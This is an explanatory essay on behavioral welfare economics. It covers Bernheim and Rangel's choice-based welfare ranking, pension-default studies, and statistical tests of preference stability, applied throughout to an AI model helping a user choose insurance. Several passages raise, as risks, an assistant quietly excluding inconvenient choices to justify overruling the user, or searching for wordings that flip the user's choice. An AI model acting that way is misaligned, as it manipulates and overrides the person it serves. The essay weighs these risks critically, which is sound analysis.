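Bernheim and Rangel use "pruning" to mean leaving choices out of the welfare-relevant domain. As the second insurance user's fourth framing showed, enlarging the domain can only remove rankings from P*, because each ranking requires that the person never make a particular choice. Pruning can add rankings, so removing the form with the ticked box from the domain restores the ranking of the full plan above the middle plan.

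This is special to P*, because the weaker relation P′ can gain rankings as the domain grows. Suppose someone is equally willing to take tea or coffee under every counted framing. If the analyst adds one framing under which the person will take only tea, then tea P′ coffee holds, though it didn't before.

There is a limit to how many choice situations an analyst can exclude. If no counted situation included both the full plan and the lean plan, the user would never have chosen either over the other in a counted situation, and under the literal definition each would rank above the other. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that every finite set of options counts under at least one framing.

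They worry more about the opposite danger, a domain that is too broad. Their mathematics would work for a domain of all conceivable choice situations, but they warn that people are inconsistent so often and across so wide a range that using it "might render choice essentially useless as a normative guide". Anyone starting from that domain would have to narrow it, for example by removing the situations that confuse or manipulate the person.

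Economists rarely face this problem in full, but an assistant that can predict a user's reaction to any wording would. Of all the passages someone could write about two insurance plans without changing the facts, at least one would probably lead the user to choose the plan they otherwise always refuse. If the assistant counted every such passage as a framing, it would have almost no rankings left, so it must decide which ones to exclude before it can use the rule.

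Deciding which choices count gives the assistant considerable power. If a choice counts, P* ranks no available option above the one the person picked. If it doesn't count, P* may rank another option higher, and the assistant may then be able to justify overruling the person. Bernheim and Rangel want anyone who excludes choices to say so explicitly and, where possible, justify the exclusion by objective criteria. They discuss several possible grounds for exclusion.

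### Choices made on a misunderstanding

The reason Bernheim and Rangel defend most firmly for discounting a choice is that the person misperceived the options. If someone faces the options X but believes they are Y, the choice is poor evidence about X. They list several ways this can happen: people may attend to only a few of the options, forget facts that connect an option with its consequences, forecast those consequences badly, or learn from experience more slowly than the evidence allows.

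Suppose that someone picks x when a speaker describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. The choices alone give no reason to favor either. If we then learn that the room was dark, most of us would go by the choice of x, because the person probably couldn't read the written part. We would do the same if an eye doctor certified that the person was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision.

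The evidence for discarding a choice comes from outside the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel accept evidence from psychology and neuroscience, as long as the analyst uses it only to discard choices and never to replace them with a different measure of well-being. The brain has a system that learns how well a cue predicts a reward, and in earlier work on addiction they argued that repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They would therefore discount choices made in the presence of those cues and look to choices made elsewhere, such as commitments in advance. Often simpler evidence is enough. The person may say that they overlooked something, or a short test may show that they didn't know a crucial fact.

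Bernheim and Rangel would classify a choice as provisionally suspect if most people would agree that the situation made it difficult to take in the facts, even without hard evidence. Anyone who disagrees can put the choice back and see how much the conclusions change.

On this basis they define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in non-suspect situations. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the street, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right. The situation is suspect because the visitor isn't attending to the traffic, and stepping out is a mistake because the visitor would stay on the curb after noticing it. Both conditions are necessary. A user who misreads the lean plan's deductible, but would still choose the plan after reading it correctly, has not made a mistake.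 Nor has a user who understands the plan perfectly and chooses it against everyone's advice. The definition covers errors about what the options are, but does not count wanting the wrong option as a mistake.

Bernheim explains the restriction to facts by dividing a decision into two tasks. In the first, which he calls characterization, a person works out the options and what each would lead to. In the second, choice, the person selects one. Bernheim doubts that anyone will understand how people choose well enough to say which of two conflicting choices is right. He is more hopeful about finding errors in characterization, because the issues are "mostly mechanical rather than interpretive" and the analyst doesn't need a complete account of how the person decides.

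The two tasks are harder to separate than this suggests. The first insurance user takes the lean plan after reading about a quiet year. If we asked this user what a month in hospital would cost under that plan, they might give the correct figure. We still couldn't tell whether they failed to attend to the risk of illness or attended to it and gave it little weight. Their choice is suspect only if they failed to attend. We read the pedestrian's behavior as inattention because we are confident that visitors don't want to walk in front of a bus, but we have no such confidence about what the insurance user wants. And if drawing attention to one thing and away from another makes a situation suspect, the description that begins with illness is suspect too, and the assistant has to discard both choices.

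An assistant could apply this ground more easily than any of the others. It could ask the user what they would pay after a month in hospital, and set the choice aside if the answer was badly wrong. Unlike an economist with a data set, it could also clear up the misunderstanding and ask again. Bernheim and Rangel add that if analysts knew which options the person believed they had, they could keep the choice and treat it as a choice from that imagined set. In 2008 they suspected that this was mostly beyond economics, neuroscience and psychology, but an assistant that has just heard the user describe what the plan covers may know the imagined set rather well. The user can also check the assistant's judgment, because it concerns a fact and the user can usually say whether they misread it.

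In extreme cases, such as dementia or early childhood, most of a person's choices may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel then accept a limited paternalism. The analyst replaces the discarded choices with those of similar people whose decision-making is not suspect, for instance people who make the same choices in the situations that still count. An assistant with data on many users could readily find such people, but it would first have to conclude that its user can no longer decide, and that is a judgment for doctors, families and courts.

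### Coherence

An analyst might also count the choices that form a coherent pattern and ignore the isolated exceptions. But Bernheim and Rangel admit that all behavior is coherent if one looks at little enough of it, since any single choice is consistent with itself. They have no general and precise way to say when an analyst is looking at too little.

They do think coherence has a natural meaning in some contexts, and their main case is a person who overvalues the present. Suppose someone gives full weight to today's benefits and half weight to all later ones. A savings scheme called Large brings benefits of 10 today, 10 tomorrow and 50 the day after. Another, called Small, brings 9, 9 and 45, so it is worse every day. But anyone who takes Large can trade its remaining benefits tomorrow for a single benefit of 40 that day.

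Tomorrow, this person would value the rest of Large at 10 plus half of 50, or 35, so they would accept the trade, which is worth 40. The person can foresee this today, so they value Large at 10 today plus half of the 40 they would get tomorrow, or 30. Small is worth 9 plus half of 54, or 36, so the person picks Small, although Large was available and better on every day. If this choice counts, Large does not rank above Small.

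Bernheim remarks that anyone uncomfortable with this kind of result has implicitly judged that the situation shouldn't count. One way to make that judgment explicit is to count only decisions in which people commit to a whole plan at once, and exclude those they make in stages. Committing to a plan reflects the person's view at a single time, while deciding in stages mixes several conflicting views. Under this rule, a spending plan for an ordinary lifetime budget is a welfare optimum exactly when it is best according to the person's preferences at the very start.

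An assistant would have less success with the insurance user. The user's choices among the three plans form one coherent pattern when the description begins with illness and another, equally coherent, when it begins with a quiet year. To get an answer by removing exceptions, the assistant would have to treat one pattern as the exception, and nothing in the user's choices would support that.

### Simplicity

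The analyst might instead count only simple choices, such as those between two options, which people may understand better. Bernheim gives a case in which this would be right. Suppose we know that someone has settled preferences but takes the first acceptable option whenever there are more than two. Choices between pairs would then show what the person prefers, and choices from longer lists would obscure it. Without that knowledge, the analyst faces the problem that choices between pairs can be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

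This ground is harder for an assistant to put into practice than it appears. The assistant could offer two plans at a time and describe each briefly, but a brief description of an insurance plan leaves out most of the plan. By Bernheim and Rangel's account of what an option set is, a user who has seen only the summary may be choosing from a different set. Offering fewer plans keeps each plan intact, but shortening the descriptions may not. The assistant would have to decide which details the user can do without, and the user is badly placed to check that decision without seeing them.

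### Going by the majority

The preponderance criterion is to follow what a person usually chooses. If someone usually picks x over y and rarely y over x, the analyst ignores the exceptions. Some economists rely on this idea, at least implicitly, when they side with a person's long-term view over momentary temptation. Suppose someone can have a small reward on day 30 or a larger one on day 31. On each of the first 29 days, they would choose to wait for the larger one, but on day 30, with the small one immediately available, they would take it. The criterion favors waiting because the person would choose it on 29 of the 30 days.

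Bernheim and Rangel have two objections. First, there are many ways to count framings. Counting days favors waiting, but counting how often people actually face each kind of decision might favor taking the reward now, if most such decisions come up when the reward is at hand. Second, it is always possible to invent more variations of a framing, so the number of framings on each side means nothing by itself.

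Their other objection is that the rare situation may be the best one for deciding. Someone may understand their options only when a person explains them in one particular way, and then the choice they make after that explanation is the one to trust. People may also understand their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate and concrete. In that case, the one vote on day 30 would count for more than the other 29.

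The objection about counting is especially serious for an assistant, because it writes the framings that it would count. If it writes ten descriptions that dwell on illness and two that dwell on a quiet year, the user will choose the full plan in ten of the twelve. It could instead weight each framing by how often the user meets it, but then the companies that spend the most on advertising would have the most influence. The assistant would need some reason, independent of the user's choices, to prefer one way of counting, and whoever supplied that reason would in effect be making the choice.

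### Asking the person which framing to trust

Letting the user decide which framing should count does not settle the question, because a choice between framings has a framing of its own. Adding that choice to the domain can only weaken P*. Adding it helps only if the analyst also discards the framing that lost, which means trusting the choice about framings more than the choice it overrules. Justifying that trust by choice would require asking the user to choose between those two choices, and so on without end. In the lunch example, the person would also have to pick between Monday's view and Thursday's view before Thursday, when both fruit and cake are still distant, so the timing would favor Monday's view.

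### When no framing deserves full trust

Analysts may not find a good framing to keep. Goldin and Reck say that exclusion works well when there is some framing under which everyone is known to pick what they most prefer. For defaults and list order, they see little reason to believe that researchers observe any such framing. They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Forty percent of customers agree if they have to opt in, and 65 percent agree if they have to opt out. The opt-in form is not neutral, because it also has a default: customers who do not respond are counted as refusing.

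An analyst could also give each framing partial weight. Naik and Reck (2024) consider a planner who is uncertain about a person's true preferences because the person's choices reveal different preferences under different framings. The planner combines the framings roughly as a government might combine the interests of different citizens. If the planner is averse to risk or ambiguity, a policy becomes less attractive, other things equal, when its value varies more across framings. This approach would suit an assistant that thinks a choice was probably a mistake but isn't sure. However, it assumes that true preferences exist, which Bernheim and Rangel avoid assuming, and someone still has to set the weights.

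Bernheim and Rangel were writing for economists, who publish their reasons for leaving choices out and have colleagues to dispute them. They expected serious disagreements about a particular situation to focus narrowly on evidence about how the person processed information. An assistant that works privately for one user has no such colleagues, and it might leave out whatever choices are inconvenient. It could at least tell the user what it had left out and why. The user can check a reason like "You misread the deductible" but not one like "Most of my descriptions pointed the other way."

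## How much of people's choices is stable

If almost every choice reversed under some framing, an assistant that deferred only to stable choices would seldom have anything to defer to. Economists can measure how many options can be ranked using only stable choices. They have applied these methods carefully to workplace pensions, where the default contribution rate strongly affects how much people save.

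Suppose the most someone would pay for a pair of headphones depends on an anchor, an arbitrary number they see first, as in the experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They would pay up to $40 after seeing a low number and up to $70 after seeing a high one. If the headphones cost less than $40, the person buys them whatever the number was, so buying is unambiguously better than not buying. If they cost more than $70, the person never buys them, so keeping the money is unambiguously better. If they cost between $40 and $70, the person buys after a high number but not after a low one, so P* ranks neither option above the other.

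### What a change is worth, at least and at most

In its simplest form, Bernheim and Rangel's formula for anchored choices is U(y, z | d) = y + d·v(z), where y is now the money the person has left, z is the amount of the good, and d depends on the anchor as before. For the headphones, let v be 10 for one pair and 0 for none, and let d range from 4 to 7. Buying a pair at price p is then worth a net 10d − p dollars to the person.

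The equivalent variation of a change is the payment the person would value as much as the change. If the headphones were always worth $60 to someone and cost $55, the equivalent variation of buying them would be $5. If their value depends on the framing, no single payment is equivalent under every framing. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) uses two bounds instead. The upper bound is the smallest payment the person would take in place of the change under every framing. The lower bound is the largest payment they would pass up for the change under every framing.

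| Price | Lower bound | Upper bound | Buying is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $40 | unambiguously better |
| $55 | −$15 | $15 | ambiguous |
| $80 | −$40 | −$10 | unambiguously worse |

A negative figure means that buying is as bad as losing that much money. The bounds are $30 apart at every price because the anchor changes the person's valuation by $30, but this gap prevents a verdict only when zero lies between the bounds. If all choices count, they can never show whether a change in framing alone left someone better or worse off. So if an assistant gets a user to switch insurance plans by rewriting its description of the two plans, it can't use the user's choices to claim that the new description left the user better off.

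The bounds on a person's loss can be closer together than a strong anchor would suggest. Suppose someone who buys z liters of olive oil a month would pay d(10 − z) dollars a liter for a little more, where d can be anywhere from 1 to 1.5 depending on the anchor. Currently d is 1, and they buy 4 liters at $6 each. When the price rises to $8, they cut back to 2 liters. They pay $4 more for the oil they still buy, whatever the anchor. The 2 liters they gave up were worth 14d dollars to them and would have cost $12 at the old price, so they lose between $2 and $9 by going without them. The total loss is therefore between $6 and $13, and all the ambiguity comes from the oil they stopped buying.

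### Why so many employees keep the default

A 401(k) plan is an American workplace pension. Employees contribute a share of their salary, and the employer often adds a matching amount up to a cap. New employees who don't choose a contribution rate get the plan's default rate. Bernheim and colleagues studied a chemicals company, an insurer and a food company that had changed their defaults without changing much else about their plans. The defaults ranged from 0 to 6 percent of salary, and all three employers matched contributions up to 6 percent.

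In the basic model, each employee has an ideal rate and switches to it if the gain from leaving the default, Δ(d), is at least as large as the burden of switching, γ. The researchers inferred both from where employees cluster. A larger cluster at exactly 6 percent, where the matching stops, implies that employees respond more to the price of saving, and a larger cluster at the default implies that switching seems more burdensome to them.

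By these estimates, 40 percent of employees act as if switching were free, and the rest act as if it cost them more than $3,200 on average, assuming a $40,000 salary. Bernheim and colleagues find this hard to believe, since a typical employee would surely not give up even $100 to avoid making the choice. The trouble of filling in a form can't explain the behavior on its own.

They therefore consider theories in which the real cost is small but the framing inflates it. An employee now switches if Δ(d) ≥ D(f)·γ, where the multiplier D(f) depends on the framing f. One such theory is time inconsistency. An employee who decides on the day gives all later benefits a reduced weight β, so the effort of switching counts 1/β times as much as it would if they had committed in advance. In a naive version, the employee also expects to switch very soon. Another theory is inattention, where employees ignore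 the choice unless enough is at stake.

The multiplier must be about 100 to bring the typical real cost down to $25 or $30. Plain time inconsistency then requires a β of 0.01, far below the usual estimates. The naive version works with a β of 0.75, but only if employees remain almost certain for a year that they are about to switch. Bernheim and colleagues doubt both explanations. The theories are still useful for working out how much ambiguity a strong framing effect must cause.

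### When the framings disagree about effort

The researchers compare each default with a baseline in which every employee gets their ideal rate without effort, and express the average loss as a share of income, with an upper and a lower bound. Under plain time inconsistency, how much the effort of switching matters differs a hundredfold between framings. But the two bounds generally differ by less than half a percent of income, except when the chemicals company's default is low.

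The bounds are close because employees who keep the default make no effort and lose only future savings, which they value the same whether they decide on the day or in advance. The framings give different results only for employees who switch, and at ordinary defaults most of those find switching easy. If the default were 70 percent of salary, nearly everyone would switch, including the people who find it hardest, and the bounds would be far apart, but legal limits on contributions rule this out. The bounds can also be as much as 4 percent of earnings apart if employees decide in advance whether to switch, because then most of them do.

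Under the naive version, employees who expect to switch soon regard every default as nearly harmless, so the upper bound stays close to zero. How much the default matters then depends on the framing, but the framings don't favor different defaults.

Inattention produces a much larger gap. One bound is about 4.5 percent of income above the estimate for fully attentive employees, and the other is about the same distance below it. An inattentive employee acts as if the option they already have came with a bonus, and the framing determines which option that is. But the bonus is about the same size whatever the default is, so the two bounds move together as the default changes. An analyst can therefore compare a 3 percent default with a 6 percent default fairly precisely, even though they can't tell how far the 3 percent default falls short of the ideal.

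Under all of these theories, the best default for employees at all three companies is 6 percent, where the matching stops. With plain time inconsistency, raising the chemicals company's default from 0 to 6 percent is worth 0.99 percent of earnings as employees would judge it in advance, and 2.29 percent as they would judge it on the day. Without matching, the best defaults would be 13, 0 and 4 percent judged in advance, and 12, 1 and 5 percent judged on the day, so the two framings differ by only one percentage point at each company.

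### When the default changes what people want

The default could instead act as an anchor by suggesting how much to save. In the anchoring model, it pulls the weight an employee puts on retirement saving toward the value that would make the default ideal. If switching takes effort, people whose ideal rate is close to the default don't bother to switch, so fewer people save at rates just above or below it. An anchor pulls everyone toward the default, which produces a spike there without dips on either side.

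The anchoring model fits the data slightly better than the basic one. It also lowers the estimated average cost of switching to $54 for someone earning $40,000, which Bernheim and colleagues find reasonable. They consider anchoring the most plausible explanation of the clustering at the default.

Anchoring is also the explanation that leaves the most ambiguity. It makes the value employees place on retirement savings depend on the framing, which affects every employee, whether or not they switch. If switching costs nothing, employees think the default they are anchored to is best, whether that is 3 percent or 10 percent. If all these choices count, no default is unambiguously better than any other.

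The conflict is still large with positive switching costs. If the chemicals company had no matching and raised its default from 0 to 15 percent, the average employee would lose 2.35 percent of income judged under the lowest anchor and gain 2.89 percent judged under the highest. Comparing only the bounds at the two defaults would hide this conflict, since the upper bound falls by only 0.07 percent of income and the lower bound rises by only 0.62 percent. The anchor that gives the highest or lowest figure for an employee can change with the default, so this comparison mixes judgments made under different anchors.

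One way to reduce the ambiguity is to count only choices made under a neutral framing, with no default to act as an anchor. An employer could create this framing by requiring new employees to choose a rate before they start work. Bernheim and colleagues think counting only these choices could be justified if employees mistakenly treat a default as useful information, because they would then misunderstand their options.

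Judged under the neutral framing, the default matters a great deal to some employees, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out on average. With matching, a default of 0 rather than 6 percent costs employees an average of 0.39 percent of earnings at the chemicals company, 0.15 percent at the insurer and 0.22 percent at the food company. Higher defaults also cost employers more in matching payments and the government more in tax relief, so the researchers conclude that the best default for society is zero.

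Nobody in the data chose under a neutral framing, so the researchers simulated one by setting the anchor's effect to zero in their model. They acknowledge that justifying this would require a better understanding of anchoring. It is also unclear how many employees treat a default as information. *Default as advice?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 1,076 people made hypothetical decisions about Dutch pension funds' investment policies. Preselecting an option raised the share choosing it by 19 to 28 percentage points, and by 11 to 22 points when the experimenters removed the implied advice. Some of the effect may therefore be a response to information, which Bernheim and Rangel would not count as framing, but most of it seems to remain without the advice.

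Pension defaults are a hard case because people know little about the rate they are choosing and can easily leave it alone. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin applied P* and a similar relation to a wider range of choices, using standard data sets from the laboratory and the field. They found that the relations usually leave little ambiguity about what should be selected from each set of options. This is encouraging for an assistant that uses only the choices its user happens to make, but less so for one that searches for wordings that might change the user's mind.

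### When each person chooses only once

The 401(k) study needs a model of how employees would choose under framings they never faced. Goldin and Reck also see each person choose under only one framing, but they try to avoid committing to one explanation of framing effects. They make four assumptions about a choice between two options under two framings.

- Frame separability: the framing does not change which option a person prefers.
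- Frame exogeneity: the framing a person gets has nothing to do with how they would choose. Assigning framings at random guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same option under both framings prefers that option.
- Frame monotonicity: the framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In their internet company example, 40 percent of customers share their data under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out. The 40 percent who opt in go against the default, so by frame monotonicity they would also share if sharing were the default. Similarly, the 35 percent who opt out would also refuse under opt-in. If the company assigned the two forms at random, both percentages apply to the same population, so 40 + 35 = 75 percent of customers are consistent choosers, who would make the same choice on either form. Of these, 40/75, or 53 percent, prefer to share.

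The other 25 percent accept whichever default they get. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share is therefore between 40 percent, if none of this group does, and 65 percent, if all of them do. In general, if a proportion *a* of people choose an option when it isn't the default and a proportion *b* choose it when it is, then a proportion *a* + 1 − *b* choose consistently, and the proportion who prefer the option is between *a* and *b*.

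Goldin and Reck mention that some people think inconsistent choosers have no preferences worth respecting. On that view, the analysis ends with the 53 percent. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's position, which leaves the two options unranked for the other 25 percent. Anyone who believes those customers have a hidden preference still has to find out what it is.

Monotonicity fails if some customers do the opposite of the default, perhaps because they resent being steered. Suppose 10 percent of the company's customers are contrary in this way. They go against the default on both forms, so the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent choosers, once as sharing and once as refusing. The true consistent choosers are then the 30 percent of customers who always share and the 25 percent who always refuse, and 55 percent of this group prefer to share. Goldin and Reck show that ignoring contrary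 people always pulls the estimate toward one half, so the real majority among consistent choosers is at least as large as the estimated one.

Contrary people can cause much larger errors in conclusions about the population as a whole. Suppose 20 percent of customers always share their data, 5 percent always refuse, 40 percent follow the default and 35 percent do the opposite. Then 55 percent share on the opt-in form and 60 percent on the opt-out form. If everyone in the last two groups really prefers to refuse, 80 percent of customers prefer to refuse, although a majority share on both forms. An assistant that treated the majority's choice under every framing as the majority's preference would be wrong in this case.

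### What the pension data support

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health care and insurance company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in April 1998. The share who joined rose from 49.1 percent, when employees had to opt in, to 85.9 percent. If the four assumptions hold, 63.2 percent of employees are consistent choosers, and 77.7 percent of those prefer to join.

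The estimate for all employees depends on what else one assumes.

| Assumptions | Employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35.0 to 100 percent |
| All four | 49.1 to 85.9 percent |
| All four, and preferring to join goes with being consistent | 49.1 to 77.7 percent |
| All four, and consistent and inconsistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences | 75.0 percent |
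| All four, and employees keep an unwanted default only when little is at stake for them | 69.2 percent |

The third row has some support in the data, because groups with more consistent choosers also contain more people who prefer to join. The share of consistent choosers is about 40 percentage points higher among employees earning over $50,000 than among those earning less than $20,000, after adjusting for age, race and sex. The last row, which relies on a specific model of behavior, implies that 56.1 percent of the inconsistent employees prefer to join. Matching employees by pay, age, sex and race gives 70.9 percent instead, and choices under these two framings can't show which estimate is right.

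The stable choices do seem to reflect real differences between employees. In every group under 30 and earning less than $20,000, a majority of consistent choosers prefer not to join. Employees at this company keep the employer's matching payments only if they stay for two years, and consistent choosers more often opt out of the plan in groups that tend to leave earlier. Differences in preferences for joining account for over 90 percent of the differences between groups in how many people stay two years. Opting out makes sense for employees who expect to lose the match, though younger and poorer employees might also be more tempted by money now, whatever the default.

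Goldin and Reck suggest learning about inconsistent choosers by making some people less sensitive to the framing. For example, the internet company might give a random group of customers more time to decide. Suppose that with more time 45 percent share on the opt-in form and 50 percent on the opt-out form. Then 45 percent consistently share and 50 percent consistently don't, so 95 percent are consistent choosers, 20 points more than before. Consistent sharers account for only 5 of those 20 points, having risen from 40 to 45 percent. So a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to share, compared with 53 percent of those who were already consistent. The calculation assumes that extra time makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change what anyone prefers.

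Response times also provide evidence of people's preferences. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) starts from the finding that people decide faster when they lean more strongly toward one option. It assumes that two opposite defaults distort an indifferent person's choice equally. That person would accept either default slowly, so anyone who accepts a default faster than that prefers it. On the two forms, 65 percent of customers share when sharing is the default, and 60 percent refuse when refusing is. These figures add up to 125 percent because customers without a strong preference appear in both. One can apply the same time limit to both forms, leaving out slower answers, and lower it until the total is 100 percent. If 52 percent then share and 48 percent refuse, those are the estimated preferences.

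Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an earlier experiment that included a neutral framing. It predicted what people would choose under that framing very accurately, and better than the alternatives in the literature. This is good evidence that stable preferences can underlie some framing effects, at least across a group. But they warn that people also respond slowly for other reasons, such as the complexity of the question. An assistant would face this problem constantly, because a user who takes ten minutes to answer may just be doing something else.

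### From many users to one

Suppose an assistant has data on thousands of the internet company's users, each of whom saw one form. It can estimate that 75 percent of them are consistent choosers. What it learns about one user depends on whether that user went against the default.

If frame monotonicity holds, a user who shared on the opt-in form would also have shared on the opt-out form. If the user refused on the opt-in form, the assistant can't tell whether they would have refused on both. Out of every 100 customers, 60 refuse on the opt-in form but only 35 would refuse on both, so the chance that this user's refusal is stable is 35/60, or 58 percent. Similarly, 65 customers share on the opt-out form but only 40 would share on both, so the chance that a user's choice to share on that form is stable is 40/65, or 62 percent.

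More data on other users would make these percentages more accurate but would not show which group this user belongs to. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) makes a similar point about marketing, where the people most affected are very hard to identify without data on individuals. Dividing users by income or age helps somewhat. If the assistant knows that nearly everyone like this user chooses consistently, it can be more confident that the user's choice is stable, but it would still be treating a fact about similar people as the user's own will.

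The assistant can't confirm frame monotonicity for one user either. It can check whether any group of users moves in the wrong direction, as Goldin and Reck did when they found that every group of employees joined more often under automatic enrollment. But every group could still include a few people who move the wrong way, and the user who went against the default might be one of them.

Whether someone chooses consistently also depends on which framings are compared, so an assistant couldn't record it once and rely on it. In *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, de Bresser and Knoef (2025) gave Dutch survey respondents a choice between keeping, suspending and doubling their pension contributions. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. But the first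 default mostly affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the second affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and especially impulsive people. Someone who resists one default may go along with another. The 75 percent who chose consistently in the privacy example were therefore consistent only across those two forms, and adding a third form could lower that figure but not raise it.

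The assistant also can't count on people to resist a default that doesn't suit them. Netspar's *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* reports that people for whom a default may be unsuitable choose it just as often as others, even online, where changing it takes little effort. If a user accepted a default that seems wrong for their circumstances, the assistant can't tell from that alone whether they wanted it.

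To find out whether this user's choice is stable, the assistant needs to know what they would choose on the other form. It could ask, but Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people see the framings may affect their choices.

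## Testing one person across many framings

Working out P* is simple once an assistant has one user's answers under many framings. It is harder to get enough answers and to tell whether a surprising one came from the framing, the user's carelessness or the assistant's own mistake.

### From a list of options to a ranking

The assistant could take six steps to find out whether its user really never chooses the middle insurance plan when the full plan is available.

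1. Fix the options and the facts that every description will include.
2. Decide which variations count as framings, and only then write the wordings. They might differ in the order of the plans, the opening topic, and whether costs appear by the month or by the year.
3. Obtain the user's choice from every set of plans under each framing, by asking or by predicting.
4. Repeat some questions word for word, to see how often the answer changes when the question doesn't.
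5. Work out P*, starting with every possible ranking of one plan above another and deleting those that a choice contradicts.
6. Defer to the rankings that remain, and tell the user which plans their choices leave unranked.

The rule in step 2 has to come before the answers. Otherwise the assistant could throw out whichever wordings spoiled the result it expected.

Step 3 quickly requires more choices than a person can make. With three plans, thirty framings require 120 choices, or 90 if the user is consistent enough under each framing that pairs are enough. Ten plans would require 30,390 choices, or 1,350 with pairs alone. The assistant would have to predict nearly all of them.

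### What thirty matching answers show

Suppose the assistant draws n wordings at random from a large pool of counted framings, and the user picks the full plan over the middle plan every time. If the user would pick the middle plan under a share q of the pool, the chance that all n draws miss those framings is (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, if 2 percent of the framings reverse the choice and the assistant tries fifty, it misses all the reversing ones with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

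The same formula gives the largest share of reversing framings, q, that a test with no reversals fails to rule out. For thirty matching answers, the assistant solves (1 − q)³⁰ = 0.05 and gets a q of 9.5 percent. If more than 9.5 percent of the framings reversed the choice, thirty matching answers would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. The assistant can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that q is at most 9.5 percent, which means that almost one framing in ten may still reverse the choice.

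| Matching answers in a row | Share of reversing framings still possible at 95 percent confidence | Chance of missing every reversal if 2 percent of framings reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 82 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 55 percent |
| 50 | 5.8 percent | 36 percent |
| 150 | 2.0 percent | 5 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 0.2 percent |

The possible share shrinks with more answers but never reaches zero. P* requires zero, so 2 percent does as much damage as 40 percent.

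The assistant can get around this in two ways. It can test every framing on a short list, but then it knows the ranking only for that list, and an advertisement may later describe the plans differently. Or, if it knows how a framing affects choices, it may need to test only a few versions, as in the anchoring example, where checking the two most extreme anchors was enough.

The assistant could also make a weaker claim, such as "you would change your mind under fewer than one in ten of these descriptions". That may be useful, but the figure depends on which descriptions the assistant included. Bernheim and Rangel made this objection to counting framings.

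### Looking for the framing that reverses the answer

Random sampling estimates how common reversals are. To find out whether any exist, the assistant should predict which wordings are most likely to change the user's mind and try those first. Suppose again that 2 percent of the wordings in the pool reverse the choice, but 10 percent of the ones the assistant selects do. With fifty questions, its chance of missing every reversal falls from 36 percent to about half a percent. It could do even better by repeatedly rewriting a promising description and keeping each change that brings the user closer to switching.

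When an assistant searches for a framing that reverses a person's choice and finds none, the result is harder to interpret than a random sample of framings with no reversals. Thirty random framings support an estimate of how often reframing would reverse the choice, even if the assistant is bad at predicting which framings will. A failed search shows only that this assistant didn't find a reversal, and a more inventive one might.

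A successful search has a different problem, because the wording it finds is likely to be extreme. For example, the user might choose the middle plan only after reading a description so convoluted that they lose track of the deductible. If the assistant confirms that the user misunderstood the plan, it can leave that choice out of the domain. But it has no reason to exclude a choice made from a clear and accurate description just because that description took five hundred attempts to find.

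### One careless answer

Asking more questions also gives the user more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the user always prefers the full plan to the middle plan but ticks the wrong box 3 percent of the time. The chance of at least one wrong tick is 60 percent over thirty questions and 99 percent over 150, the number needed to bring the possible share of reversals down to 2 percent. If the assistant treats every answer as a true preference, a test long enough to be informative will almost certainly eliminate the ranking, even for someone whose preference never varies.

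To guard against slips, the assistant could repeat the question in the same wording and accept a reversal only if the user gives the same surprising answer three times in a row. A user who slips 3 percent of the time would then have only a 0.4 percent chance of producing a false reversal anywhere in 150 framings.

This remedy can also hide real indecision. Suppose a user picks the middle plan three times in ten, whatever the wording. The chance that they pick it three times in a row under a given framing is 2.7 percent, so across thirty framings the assistant would accept no reversal 44 percent of the time and would conclude that the user firmly prefers the full plan. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, this user is willing to choose either plan, so P* should leave the two unranked.

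The assistant can usually tell the two users apart by counting their first answers. The undecided user would pick the middle plan in about nine of the thirty, and the careless one in about one. The assistant should also repeat some of the questions that got the answers it expected. If it repeats only those with surprising answers, the user gets extra chances to return to the expected answer and none to depart from it, which makes them look more stable than they are.

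### Answers that change when the question doesn't

Real people change their answers more often than 3 percent of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. The analysis covers 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

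On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would do so about 35 percent of the time. People were steadiest, at 6 percent, when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. At that rate, the chance of departing from the usual answer at least once in thirty questions is 84 percent.

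Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain the inconsistency. People were less consistent when the options were close by their own standards, when they considered more features and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to answer. Careless people would be more likely to answer quickly.

Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time, so that people wouldn't recognize the repeated comparisons. A person who switched may therefore have answered at random or responded to the new layout, and the data can't show which. An assistant would have to repeat some questions in the same layout to find out, but the user might remember the earlier answer and give it again.

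Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were tired, an assistant should probably go by their earlier answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell which explanation is right from an individual's choices alone, even over several sessions, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

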